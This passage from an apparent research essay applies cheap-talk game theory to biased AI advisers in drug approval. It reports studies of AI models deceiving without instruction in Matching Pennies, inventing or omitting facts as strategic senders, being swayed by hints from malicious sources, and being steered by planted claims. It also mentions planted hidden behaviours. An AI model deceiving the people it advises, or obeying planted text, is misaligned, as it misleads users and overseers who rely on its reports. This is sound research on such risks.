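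Requiring both predictors to report "safe" also lets either one block a drug. If the likely captor is a rival who wants every drug refused, two independent predictors with a *q* of 5% would block nearly 10% of safe drugs. Taking the majority verdict of three such predictors reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to about 0.7%, whether the captors want drugs approved or refused.

### Why predictors fail together

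Consulting two predictors may be no better than consulting one if both have the same source of bias. If one developer made both, an insider who can change one can probably change the other. Predictors from different developers may have learned from the same documents, so false trial reports planted there could affect both. If one company builds its predictor by further training another company's model, the predictor may inherit any slant the original had.

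The correlation between captures is hard to measure, but researchers have measured it for ordinary errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. It leaves out questions that both got right so that two models don't look related merely because both are good. The errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, which suggests that models are converging on the same mistakes as they improve.

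Some of this agreement may be innocent. As the paper acknowledges, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those more often. But shared errors make a second predictor less informative to the committee, whatever their cause. If two clean predictors each misjudge 5% of drugs and their errors are independent, two verdicts of "safe" multiply the odds that a drug is safe by 361. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 35. If the committee picks the two most accurate predictors on the market, it may get two that make the same mistakes.

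### Advisers who can contradict each other

So far, each predictor has behaved the same way whatever the other does, but human advisers can respond to each other. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's game to two experts who speak in turn. It shows that the decision-maker never gains by consulting both experts if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if their biases are opposed.

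An adviser will expose an exaggeration only if they gain by doing so. Suppose the best dose is 0.50 and the representative claims 0.54. A second adviser who also wants high doses would only lose by objecting.

An adviser who wants low doses is different. Suppose the representative wants the dose to be 1/3 too high, and a rival company's scientist, who speaks second, wants it 1/3 too low. With biases this large, neither could tell the committee anything alone. Together they can sustain the following pattern:

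- If the best dose is at least 2/3, the representative names it. Otherwise the representative says only that it is lower than 2/3, and the committee sets 1/3.
- When the representative names a dose, the scientist can accept or object. If the scientist accepts, the committee sets the named dose. If the scientist objects, it sets a dose 2/3 lower.

Suppose the best dose is 0.80, which makes the scientist's favourite dose about 0.47. If the representative reports 0.80, accepting the claim leads to a dose of 0.80 and objecting leads to 0.13. These are equally far from 0.47, so the scientist has no reason to object. If the representative claims 0.90 instead, objecting leads to 0.23, which the scientist prefers to 0.90. Exaggerating would get the representative 0.23 instead of 0.80, so the representative tells the truth. The committee's expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.025.

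Reports of low doses stay vague because the representative can exploit the scientist's objections. If the committee tried to learn more and set some doses below 1/3, the representative would claim a dose of 1, provoke an objection, and get 1/3 instead. Krishna and Morgan show that two experts who speak once each never reveal everything, but that full revelation can be possible in a longer debate with rebuttals.

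In my example the scientist never objects, so the committee never sees evidence against its belief that an objection means a dose 2/3 lower. If advisers sometimes made honest mistakes, the committee would hear objections caused by those mistakes. After an objection to 0.90, its best guess might be about 0.45, and the scientist would then object to true claims as well.

Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argues that full revelation on a single scale can fail when advisers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose two advisers who both want high doses report at the same time, and the committee always takes the lower figure. Neither can gain by exaggerating alone, so both might as well be honest. But if each adviser has a tiny chance of misreading the data, either could be the mistaken one when the reports differ, and the committee's best response is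 to set a dose about halfway between them. An adviser can then get exactly the dose they want by overstating by twice their bias. Since real predictors often disagree by accident, a user can't rely on schemes in which disagreement never happens.

### Asking each adviser about a different thing

Asking several advisers can help more when the committee has more than one thing to decide. Battaglini (2002) shows that full revelation is then generically possible, however large the conflict of interest.

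Suppose the committee must set both the dose and the length of treatment. The manufacturer wants a higher dose, an insurer wants shorter treatment, and neither has a stake in the other decision. The committee can ask the manufacturer about the length and the insurer about the dose, and neither has a reason to lie.

The method also works when the interests overlap. Suppose the insurer wants the length to be 0.3 shorter and the dose 0.1 lower. The committee could take the dose from the insurer and announce that it will cut the length by 0.1 for every 0.3 the insurer adds to the dose. A very small misreport then gains the insurer as much on one measure as it loses on the other, and a larger one leaves it worse off. The committee asks the manufacturer for a single number, the length plus a third of the dose, and uses the insurer's dose to work out the length. If the manufacturer inflates that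 number, only the length changes, and the manufacturer doesn't want a longer treatment.

In general, the committee lets each adviser move the decision only in a direction in which the adviser's interests agree with its own. Two advisers cover both dimensions as long as their biases don't lie along the same line. If both were biased only toward a higher dose, the committee could believe either of them about the length but neither about the dose. Battaglini's draft shows that the result still holds when the advisers make small mistakes, and that they don't need to know each other's interests.

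The draft opens with the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while the car industry's side argued almost entirely about the economy. The draft treats this as a case where advisers with conflicts on different dimensions together conveyed a lot of information. But each side talked about the issue it cared about most, whereas in the dose example the committee trusts each adviser on the issue where they have no stake.

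Battaglini assumes that the state has no limits, but a dose or a length of treatment has a maximum, and this can undo the result. Suppose the right length is already the maximum and the insurer understates the dose a little. The committee then calculates a length above the maximum, so it knows one of the two has lied. If it keeps the lower dose and caps the length, the insurer gains. If it raises the dose, a manufacturer who wanted a higher dose could create the same contradiction by inflating its own number. The size of the conflict therefore matters again. When the biases are small, the committee can threaten a decision that both would dislike, but when they are very large, every available decision rewards one of the possible liars.

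A user can use part of this idea without the rest of the theory. If the committee suspects that one predictor favours company A and another favours company B, it can ask the first about B's drugs and the second about A's. The committee needs to know which way each predictor is likely to lean, as it does in Battaglini's model.

### Competition among misaligned advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, several AI providers each fix a conversation rule that determines how their system will respond to anything the user says. The user knows the rules, talks to the systems and then acts. As in the prosecutor's game, the providers commit in advance. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a deployed model's weights are fixed.

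If some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, with nonnegative weights, is within *ε* of the user's payoff for every action and state, after adding a constant if necessary, then the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2*ε* lower than it would be with one perfectly aligned adviser. This condition can hold even if no single provider wants what the user wants.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right one of two drugs and 0 for the wrong one. Each sponsor's AI shares that payoff but also gets 2 whenever the doctor prescribes the sponsor's drug. Each AI therefore gets more when the doctor wrongly prescribes its sponsor's drug than when the doctor rightly prescribes the rival's. But the average of the two AIs' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1, because the doctor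 always prescribes exactly one of the drugs, so *ε* is zero.

If the doctor did worse in some equilibrium than with an honest adviser, the average of the two AIs' payoffs would also be lower than under honesty. At least one AI would then gain by switching to complete honesty on its own, so this could not be an equilibrium. This assumes that the doctor would act the same way whichever AI became honest, which is true if one honest adviser is enough to show the best action.

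The guarantee can also hold without that requirement. If the user evaluates all the systems and signs up with only the one that gives the best results, any provider that switches to the rule that is best for the user wins the contract.

Two kinds of experiment support parts of this. The first tests whether a mixture of AI judgments can match a user better than any one of them. Collina and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, score 1,000 ethical scenarios as the "user". They created 100 imperfect advisers by giving the same model 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted average of the advisers, with weights adding to one, had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. For films, where the "user" was people's average rating, it was about 71% lower. An equal-weight average of all 100 advisers did worse on films than the best single adviser.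 On opinion surveys, weighted mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers better than any one model did.

We can learn little from these results about sponsors with motives, since most of the advisers aimed at the same target and differed by random variation. The theorem also uses the largest gap between the mixture and the user, while the experiments measure an average gap. The second kind of experiment computed the equilibria of small games with one to five or six providers. The user's payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it, and adding a second provider usually raised the payoff substantially.

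For competition to help, providers have to know that they are competing. In a counterexample, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each design their evidence without considering the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted along with all of the innocent. The judge hears both and decides two-thirds of cases correctly, no better than if she convicted everyone. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's plan would clear a few of the innocent, and the judge would then convict nearly everyone else. The defence lawyer would then gain by revealing more. By the theorem, the two reach an equilibrium only when the judge decides every case correctly.

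Collina and colleagues don't analyse collusion, and their proof considers only one provider switching at a time. In the doctor example, two sponsors who pooled their profits would gain nothing by misleading the doctor, since their joint payoff rises and falls with the doctor's. If the second sponsor instead gets 8 for a sale and the first still gets 2, competition still protects the doctor, because weights of 0.8 on the first sponsor and 0.2 on the second cancel their interests in making a sale. But a cartel would always recommend the second drug, even when it was the wrong one, and share the proceeds.

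The condition fails when all the providers share a bias. If both AIs had the same sponsor, no weighting would remove the preference for its drug, and *ε* would be 1. The guarantee of "within 2" would then be trivial, because the doctor's payoff only runs from 0 to 1. Two rival sponsors may also share a bias toward prescribing some drug when the best treatment is none.

The theorem doesn't cover biased beliefs that all the predictors share. It assumes that everyone starts from the same correct prior and that the user draws the right conclusions from the systems' reports. Competition can give a provider a reason to disclose what it knows, but if every predictor's beliefs leave out slow liver damage, none of them can disclose it.

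### When the first adviser expects a second opinion

A second source can also change what the first one recommends. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an adviser whose client may also consult an AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the AI will recommend, for instance by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

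The client takes a weighted average of their own initial view and whatever advice they get. Let *p* be the probability that the client consults the AI, and *t* the weight they then give it, relative to the combined weight of the adviser and their own view. The adviser wants the final decision to be as close as possible to a target. For a client with no initial view, the best recommendation is the target plus

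(target − AI's figure) × *pt* / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*)

Suppose the adviser wants a dose of 0.60, the AI recommends 0.40, and a client who consults both gives them equal weight, so *t* is 1.

| Probability of consulting the AI | Adviser's recommendation | Dose without the AI | Dose with the AI | Adviser's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | n/a | 0 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.0040 |
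| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.0044 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.0028 |
| 100% | 0.80 | n/a | 0.60 | 0 |

The adviser loses nothing if the client never consults the AI or always does, because a single recommendation can then produce exactly the right result. If the client consults it only sometimes, the same recommendation has to work both with and without the AI, and the loss is largest when *p* is 1 − 1/(*t* + 2), or two-thirds here. The adviser's loss also grows as the client trusts the AI more. The shift is largest at a middling level of trust, because an adviser can do little to offset an AI that the client trusts almost completely.

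Whether the shift is good for the client depends on whether the adviser or the AI is right. If the best dose is 0.60, the adviser is correcting the AI's mistake. Suppose instead that the best dose is 0.40 and the adviser is biased, so that clients would take 0.60 without any AI. When half of clients consult the AI, those who don't take 0.64 and those who do take 0.52. Consulting it helps only because the adviser can't be sure who will do so. If all clients consult it, the adviser cancels the AI's influence and everyone is back at 0.60.

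This depends on clients taking the adviser's figure at face value, as Liu and Sinchaisri assume. A client who knew the adviser's target and method could undo the shift. A company's own AI system could make the same adjustment as a human adviser if its builder expected users to check its answers against a popular chatbot.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants, who received preset figures labelled as advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw figures from both AIs, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. A simple version of the adviser's strategy, which assumed that people ignored their own guesses and weighted the two AIs equally, reduced the average error compared with unadjusted advice but didn't eliminate it. Of the participants who had to type in a code to see the personal AI's figure,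 some didn't try and others failed, so an adviser would find it hard to estimate *p* by counting who has access to an assistant.

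## Do AI systems behave like the experts in these models?

The theories so far assume a sender who works out which message serves it best and a receiver who interprets that message correctly. Researchers have recently put AI systems in both roles. As senders, language models reveal far more than a strategic expert would in Crawford and Sobel's game, but they mislead more in games that reward misleading. As receivers, they shift their answers towards those of untrustworthy sources.

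### Language models in the dose game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, under the same rules as the dose example. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. They used five biases (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and the same 200 states in every condition.

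They registered a plan in advance for four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), which produced 12,000 messages. They then added new conditions and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3), which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. Their pooled figures leave out Llama because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

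To compare the messages with the theory, they estimated how much of the uncertainty about the state each model's messages removed, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. I calculated the last column of the table myself.

| Bias | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Squared error in the best equilibrium | Squared error if a user takes "state plus bias" literally |
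|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But they conveyed 1.8 times as much information as the best equilibrium at the smallest positive bias, and 4.5 times as much at the largest. The models mostly sent a bare number, the state plus the bias, rather than dividing the scale into intervals. With no bias, they reported the state exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus 0.01.

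These reports may not be lies. If the best dose is 0.50 and the bias is 0.04, "0.54" is false as a statement about the best dose, but it is also the dose the model was told to prefer. Because the report is only a number, it could be a claim about the best dose or a request for the preferred one. The pattern also fits the costly-talk model of Kartik and colleagues with a cost weight of 1, where the overstatement equals the bias. The prompt attached no cost to lying, though, so any such cost would have to come from the models' training.

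Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that the wording of the prompt had a negligible effect. One version told the model to maximise its own payoff, one stressed accurate and honest communication, and one was neutral. All three versions stated the bias as a number, so a model could add it to the state whatever the tone of the instructions.

### What "state plus bias" is worth to a user

A user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state exactly, because the models, unlike a strategic sender, didn't add more bias in anticipation of this correction.

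A user who doesn't know about the bias and takes the report literally is wrong by the size of the bias every time, just as if the sender had made the decision. With a bias of 0.04, the squared error is about an eighth of that in the best equilibrium. A credulous user of these models would therefore do better than a sophisticated user who faced a strategic expert.

But all the credulous user's errors go in the same direction, which matters when the decision is yes or no. If the number were the probability that a drug is safe and the model added four percentage points, a committee that required 90% would approve every drug whose actual probability was between 86% and 90%.

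A user who suspects a bias can subtract its expected size. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12. Subtracting 0.06 from every report leaves an error of 0.06 either way, which halves the expected squared error from 0.0072 to 0.0036. Because the model adds the same amount every time, the user can tell which bias it has after learning the true state in a single case.

### Knowing the equilibrium without using it

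The models may have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the strategic answer. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without a reasoning step almost never did. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 put two of its boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51.

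Producing the right intervals on request doesn't prove that a model derived them. In a control condition, the researchers named two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did this in at most 2%, and GPT-5.5 used the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9". The formula for the intervals is standard and very likely in the training data, so even Gemini may have recalled it.

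Following the correct hint raised the models' own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This happened because the experiment's receiver is a statistical rule that the researchers fitted to each model's messages. The rule subtracts whatever amount a model adds, whether 0.04 or 0.08, so exaggeration gains nothing and the sender does best to reveal everything.

The rule in effect puts the model in the position of a representative who has committed to a reporting method. The prompt didn't describe the rule, so the models' openness can't have been a calculated response to it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do in situations where vagueness is an advantage.

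The rule for reading messages also produced a serious error, which the researchers found and corrected. Their original version took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from that number to the state. This works for bare numbers, but after the hint it reduced "Interval 7" to 7 and a message that put the state between 0.51 and 0.74 to 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had named the exact interval in 80% of its messages, yet the original analysis found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17.

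The researchers then interpreted each interval as its midpoint and each label as the average state in which the model had used it. This raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the equilibrium. They also searched the messages directly for correct intervals, which required no fitted rule. A different rule, which used only a numerical summary of each message's meaning, made even the plain numbers look close to babbling. A report's value to a user likewise depends on whether the user interprets it correctly.

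### A sender that learns from its results

The language models answered each prompt once and got no feedback on what the receiver did. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that does get feedback, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and message. Each time it sends a message, it moves the matching entry towards the payoff it received. It mostly chooses messages with high entries, but occasionally picks one at random. The receiver knows how the sender currently behaves, responds in the way that is best for itself, and doesn't try to influence what the algorithm learns.

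If the two sides have the same goal, the algorithm learns to communicate even if it starts out babbling. Suppose the dose can take 21 values from 0 to 1, and the algorithm sends each message equally often whatever the best dose is, so the receiver always sets 0.5. By chance, one message becomes slightly more common when the best dose is 0.2. The receiver then sets a slightly lower dose after that message, which raises the reward when the best dose is low and reduces it when the best dose is high. The algorithm therefore learns to send the message more often for low doses and less often for high ones, which makes the message more informative.

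Calvano and colleagues prove that, in any stable outcome of this process with 21 states, the receiver gets at least 98% of what full revelation would add over no advice. The guarantee approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the receiver's share of that gain ranged from 98% to 99.5%.

The algorithm never reached full revelation in these simulations, even when it started there. Early on, it experiments by sending many random messages, and the receiver allows for this by setting doses closer to the middle. If one message in ten is random, the receiver sets a dose of 0.14 after the message for 0.10 and 0.095 after the message for 0.05. The algorithm then does better to send the message for 0.05 when the best dose is 0.10, so it comes to use one message for the lowest doses. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always prevented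 this.

Calvano and colleagues show that the algorithm never settles down if the sender's bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states. If it did settle, it would have to end up close to an equilibrium, but learning moves it away from every equilibrium. Half the gap was also the point at which honesty broke down in Wolitzky's example with four values.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm used one or a few messages for all the highest states and kept changing which messages it sent for the rest. In each lower state, it learned to send a message it had been using for a higher one. Eventually it sent the lowest message only in random experiments, so the receiver treated that message as uninformative and set a dose near the middle. The algorithm then began sending it in the middle states, and the cycle repeated.

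At any moment, this shifting language gave the receiver more information than the best equilibrium would, and both sides earned more. The algorithm gets part of the benefit of commitment because it changes its behavior only gradually. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a biased platform would gain by letting such an algorithm write its recommendations.

The receiver benefits only if it keeps up with the changes. Calvano and colleagues show that the results hold if the receiver learns faster than the sender, but they suspect that a slower receiver would get less information. A committee that has to wait years to learn how a drug turned out would be a slow receiver. A message that meant "0.20" when the committee last checked might now mean "0.10".

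The table of payoffs also limits what the results can show about modern AI. With 21 states and 21 messages, it has only 441 entries, yet the algorithm ran for at least ten million rounds in each simulation. A language model can't keep a separate entry for every situation and sentence, so it must generalise from one to another. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect the same forces to appear in more complex systems that learn from rewards.

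In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), Condorelli and Furlan ran simulations with reinforcement learners as both sender and receiver. They also found substantial communication, which tended to decline as the bias grew.

### When the listener can pay to check

In these games the receiver can't verify anything. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game in which it can check some claims. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to state. Each fact it states lowers its payoff. Half of the facts are checkable. The receiver can make a limited number of checks, each of which lowers its own payoff, and then estimates all the facts. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate some facts and get others right, and it is penalized if a reliable check exposes a false claim.

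Five language models played both roles in 30 versions of the game. The table shows average results for the smaller versions, where the receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks, apart from rounding.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
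| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

According to Mahmud and colleagues, the better senders were largely the worse receivers. Kimi was the best sender and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was a strong receiver and the worst sender. But there were only five models, and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles. The receivers were also about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent so much that it would have done better to pay less and guess.

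The senders misled in different ways. Kimi invented and exaggerated facts, which worked well in the smaller versions but less well in the larger ones, where receivers caught it more often. Gemini left out most of what it knew. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims but left out more than half of what it knew, weighted by importance. In the larger versions, no pairing was stable, because the best sender depended on the receiver and the best receiver depended on the sender.

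The researchers then varied how easily the receiver could check claims, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed the checks and the cost of making claims, Grok made far more false claims. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped making false claims but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate without checks.

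Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver. They gave it a prompt summarizing which claims the tournament's most successful receivers checked and how much those receivers spent. In the larger versions, the summary cut Grok's spending on checks by 18.7% and raised its payoff by 6.5%. A user with a small budget for checking may gain as much from learning which claims to check as from a better model.

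### Misleading messages that nobody asked for

The prompts in these experiments gave the model a reason to mislead. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models respond to such reasons without any instruction to deceive. In their main game, Matching Pennies, each player chooses A or B, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The language model chose first, then sent the other player a free-form message before that player chose. They recorded how often the message contradicted the model's choice, and ran 18 models 144 times in each condition.

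Every model sent misleading messages in at least one condition. Eleven did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. Eleven also did so more often before the other player chose than afterward, when the message could no longer affect the choice. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt significantly reduced misleading messages in eight models. It eliminated them in GPT-4, but Llama 3 70B still sent them at a fairly high rate.

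The evidence is weaker for a comparison with Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating. The results section lists four models that misled significantly less in Stag Hunt, but the discussion section mentions only one. Many models announced that they would cooperate in that game but then chose the safe option, which protected them if the other player didn't cooperate.

The highest rates of false messages in Matching Pennies were about 50%. The players' interests in that game are directly opposed, so in equilibrium messages should carry no information, and a message that is false half the time carries none. A model that always lied would be as informative as an honest one, because the other player could reverse every message. Taylor and Bergen note that a rational player would mislead half the time, but they think much stronger evidence is needed to conclude that the models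 reason this way.

Models that scored better on reasoning tests also adjusted more to the situation. Scores on a causal reasoning test had a correlation of 0.57 with the rise in misleading messages from the zero-payoff game to Matching Pennies. Models with extra training in reasoning misled more than versions without it. Both findings are correlational, and many of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

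These results don't contradict the models' openness in the dose game, where the conflict of interest was mild. Hasani Balyani's team tested biases up to 0.12, well below the 0.25 at which the theory predicts that messages convey no information.

### AI systems as listeners

A committee might ask an AI assistant to weigh a suspect predictor's report. Whether that helps depends on how well the assistant adjusts to the reliability of its sources.

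Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same hint from a friend or a dog. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question, with and without the hint, and measured how much the hint changed the odds of the suggested answer.

On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whatever the model's initial view, as Bayes' rule does for a report with a fixed likelihood ratio. But the factor was too large. The dog's suggestion added at least 2 to the log-odds in Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. That would raise an answer's chance from 25% to at least 71%.

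To test whether the models took account of reliability, Guo and colleagues stated how often the source was right and said that its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the source is right with probability *r*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

3*r*/(1 − *r*)

A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so this factor is 1 and the hint should have no effect. If the source is right less often, its suggestion is evidence against the suggested answer. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer at 25%, and even when the prompt said the source was never right.

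Raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by 361, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The hint "the answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so both models could move away from an answer when the hint explicitly rejected it. They failed to infer from a source's poor record that its answer was probably wrong.

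Warnings about motives reduced the influence of hints but did not eliminate it. When the prompt attributed the hint to "A malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models still raised the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Someone who knows the answer and wants to mislead would name a wrong option, so the odds should have fallen. In another test, the hint appeared in a passage that looked like a search result, and an explicit warning not to trust the passage weakened the effect but left it well above zero.

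Training may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial network on invented questions, with one informative source and one uninformative source. They then rewarded the network for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source suggested it. Afterwards, the network followed the uninformative source too. This shows one way the habit could arise, but they couldn't check whether it did so in the language models they tested.

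Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, find a different departure from Bayes' rule. They ran over ten million trials on twelve models in eight subjects, from arithmetic to genetics. In their account, a model multiplies the log-odds of its initial view by a weight, then adds a shift towards the answer a tool or user suggests. A Bayesian reasoner would use a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65.

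In one of their examples, a faulty calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and the calculator's report should shift the odds towards 137 by a factor of 20. A Bayesian would still favour 127 by 5 to 1. If the model instead gives its initial odds a weight of 0.4, raising them to the power 0.4, they shrink from 100 to about 6.3, and the calculator's report leaves 137 ahead by about 3 to 1.

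The two studies differ on how much weight models give their own initial view. In the hint study, the models' initial log-odds kept a weight of between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the Bayesian value, and the error was that the models gave the hint too much weight. The difference may come from the tasks or the measurements. Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned freely, while Kawada and Kellis measured the probability a model gave each possible answer. Kawada and Kellis also found that models give their own view more weight when the suggestion comes from a user than when it comes from a tool. But in both studies, the source had more influence than Bayes' rule would give it.

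Models sometimes adopt a suggested answer that they reject when asked to judge it. Kawada and Kellis asked models in separate trials to judge a suggested answer and to solve the problem with that suggestion available. On logical constraint problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they correctly rejected when asked to judge them. On science problems, the rate was as high as 99.4%. So if a committee asks an assistant whether a predictor's claim is plausible, it can't assume that the assistant's final recommendation will reflect that judgment.

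### What a biased prompt can't show about a slanted prior

The dose-game prompts gave the model the true state and a separate figure for its bias, and the other games gave it private facts and a payoff. A predictor with a slanted prior is different, because it may have no unslanted estimate to distort. When it reports 90% for a drug that deserves 50%, it is reporting its own estimate.

Some of the remedies that worked in the experiments wouldn't help if a predictor faithfully reported a slanted estimate. Reminding it that lying is wrong wouldn't correct the estimate. The slant also wouldn't shrink when the payoffs were zero or when the message came too late to matter. A user who examined the predictor's reasoning might find an ordinary argument from a mistaken starting point.

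"State plus bias" is the closest of these results to a slanted prior, because both add a fixed amount that an informed user can subtract. In the drug example, the slant adds about 2.2 to the log-odds of safety. But the models in the dose game were adding two numbers from their prompts. A neural network that has learned a slant from its training data might not shift the log-odds by the same amount for every drug, and a missing hypothesis doesn't produce a constant shift. Researchers could test whether a learned slant is constant by training one into a copy of a model, much as Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours, and comparing the copy's probabilities with the original's, but none of these experiments did so.

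The learning sender is a better guide to what a developer might do over several releases. If a developer keeps whichever version gets the most approvals, the predictor will adapt to its users as the algorithm did, and users will have to keep relearning what its reports mean. The consequence-invariance that Bengio and colleagues require would rule this out.

The results about listeners apply more directly, because an assistant that reads a report from a suspect predictor is in the same position as the models that read the hints. The models in the hint study were much smaller than leading commercial systems, which might discount better. Until someone tests this, the committee would be safer using the assistant only to find the reported probability and applying the discount itself.

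A predictor is also a listener when it learns from documents or looks things up. In the small models, a single unsupported suggestion multiplied the odds of an answer by more than seven, close to the ninefold slant in the drug example. So someone who wanted a particular answer might get it by planting a claim where the predictor will read it, without changing its prior. The Scientist AI's distinction between "someone claimed X" and "X" is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the predictor gives the claim no more weight than its source deserves.

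## Do people discount slanted advice enough?

In laboratory versions of the dose game, people believe biased advisers more than they should, and sometimes do worse than if they had listened to nobody. The small models in the hint experiments also followed sources they had reason to distrust, so a committee may make a similar mistake whether it reads a suspect report itself or relies on a model. People can also give too little weight to advice from an AI system that is honest and usually right.

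### The dose game with human players

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent the receiver one of those numbers, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the state and less the further the action was from it. The sender earned most when the action was higher than the state by the amount of the bias. Both players knew the bias, and no two students played each other more than once.

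| Sender's bias | Correlation of state and message, in the best equilibrium | Correlation of state and message, in the experiment | Receiver's average points, in the best equilibrium | Receiver's average points, in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, but by much less than the theory predicts. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information about the state and receivers ignore them. But the senders' messages still tracked the state, and the receivers still followed them, with a correlation of 0.54 between message and action.

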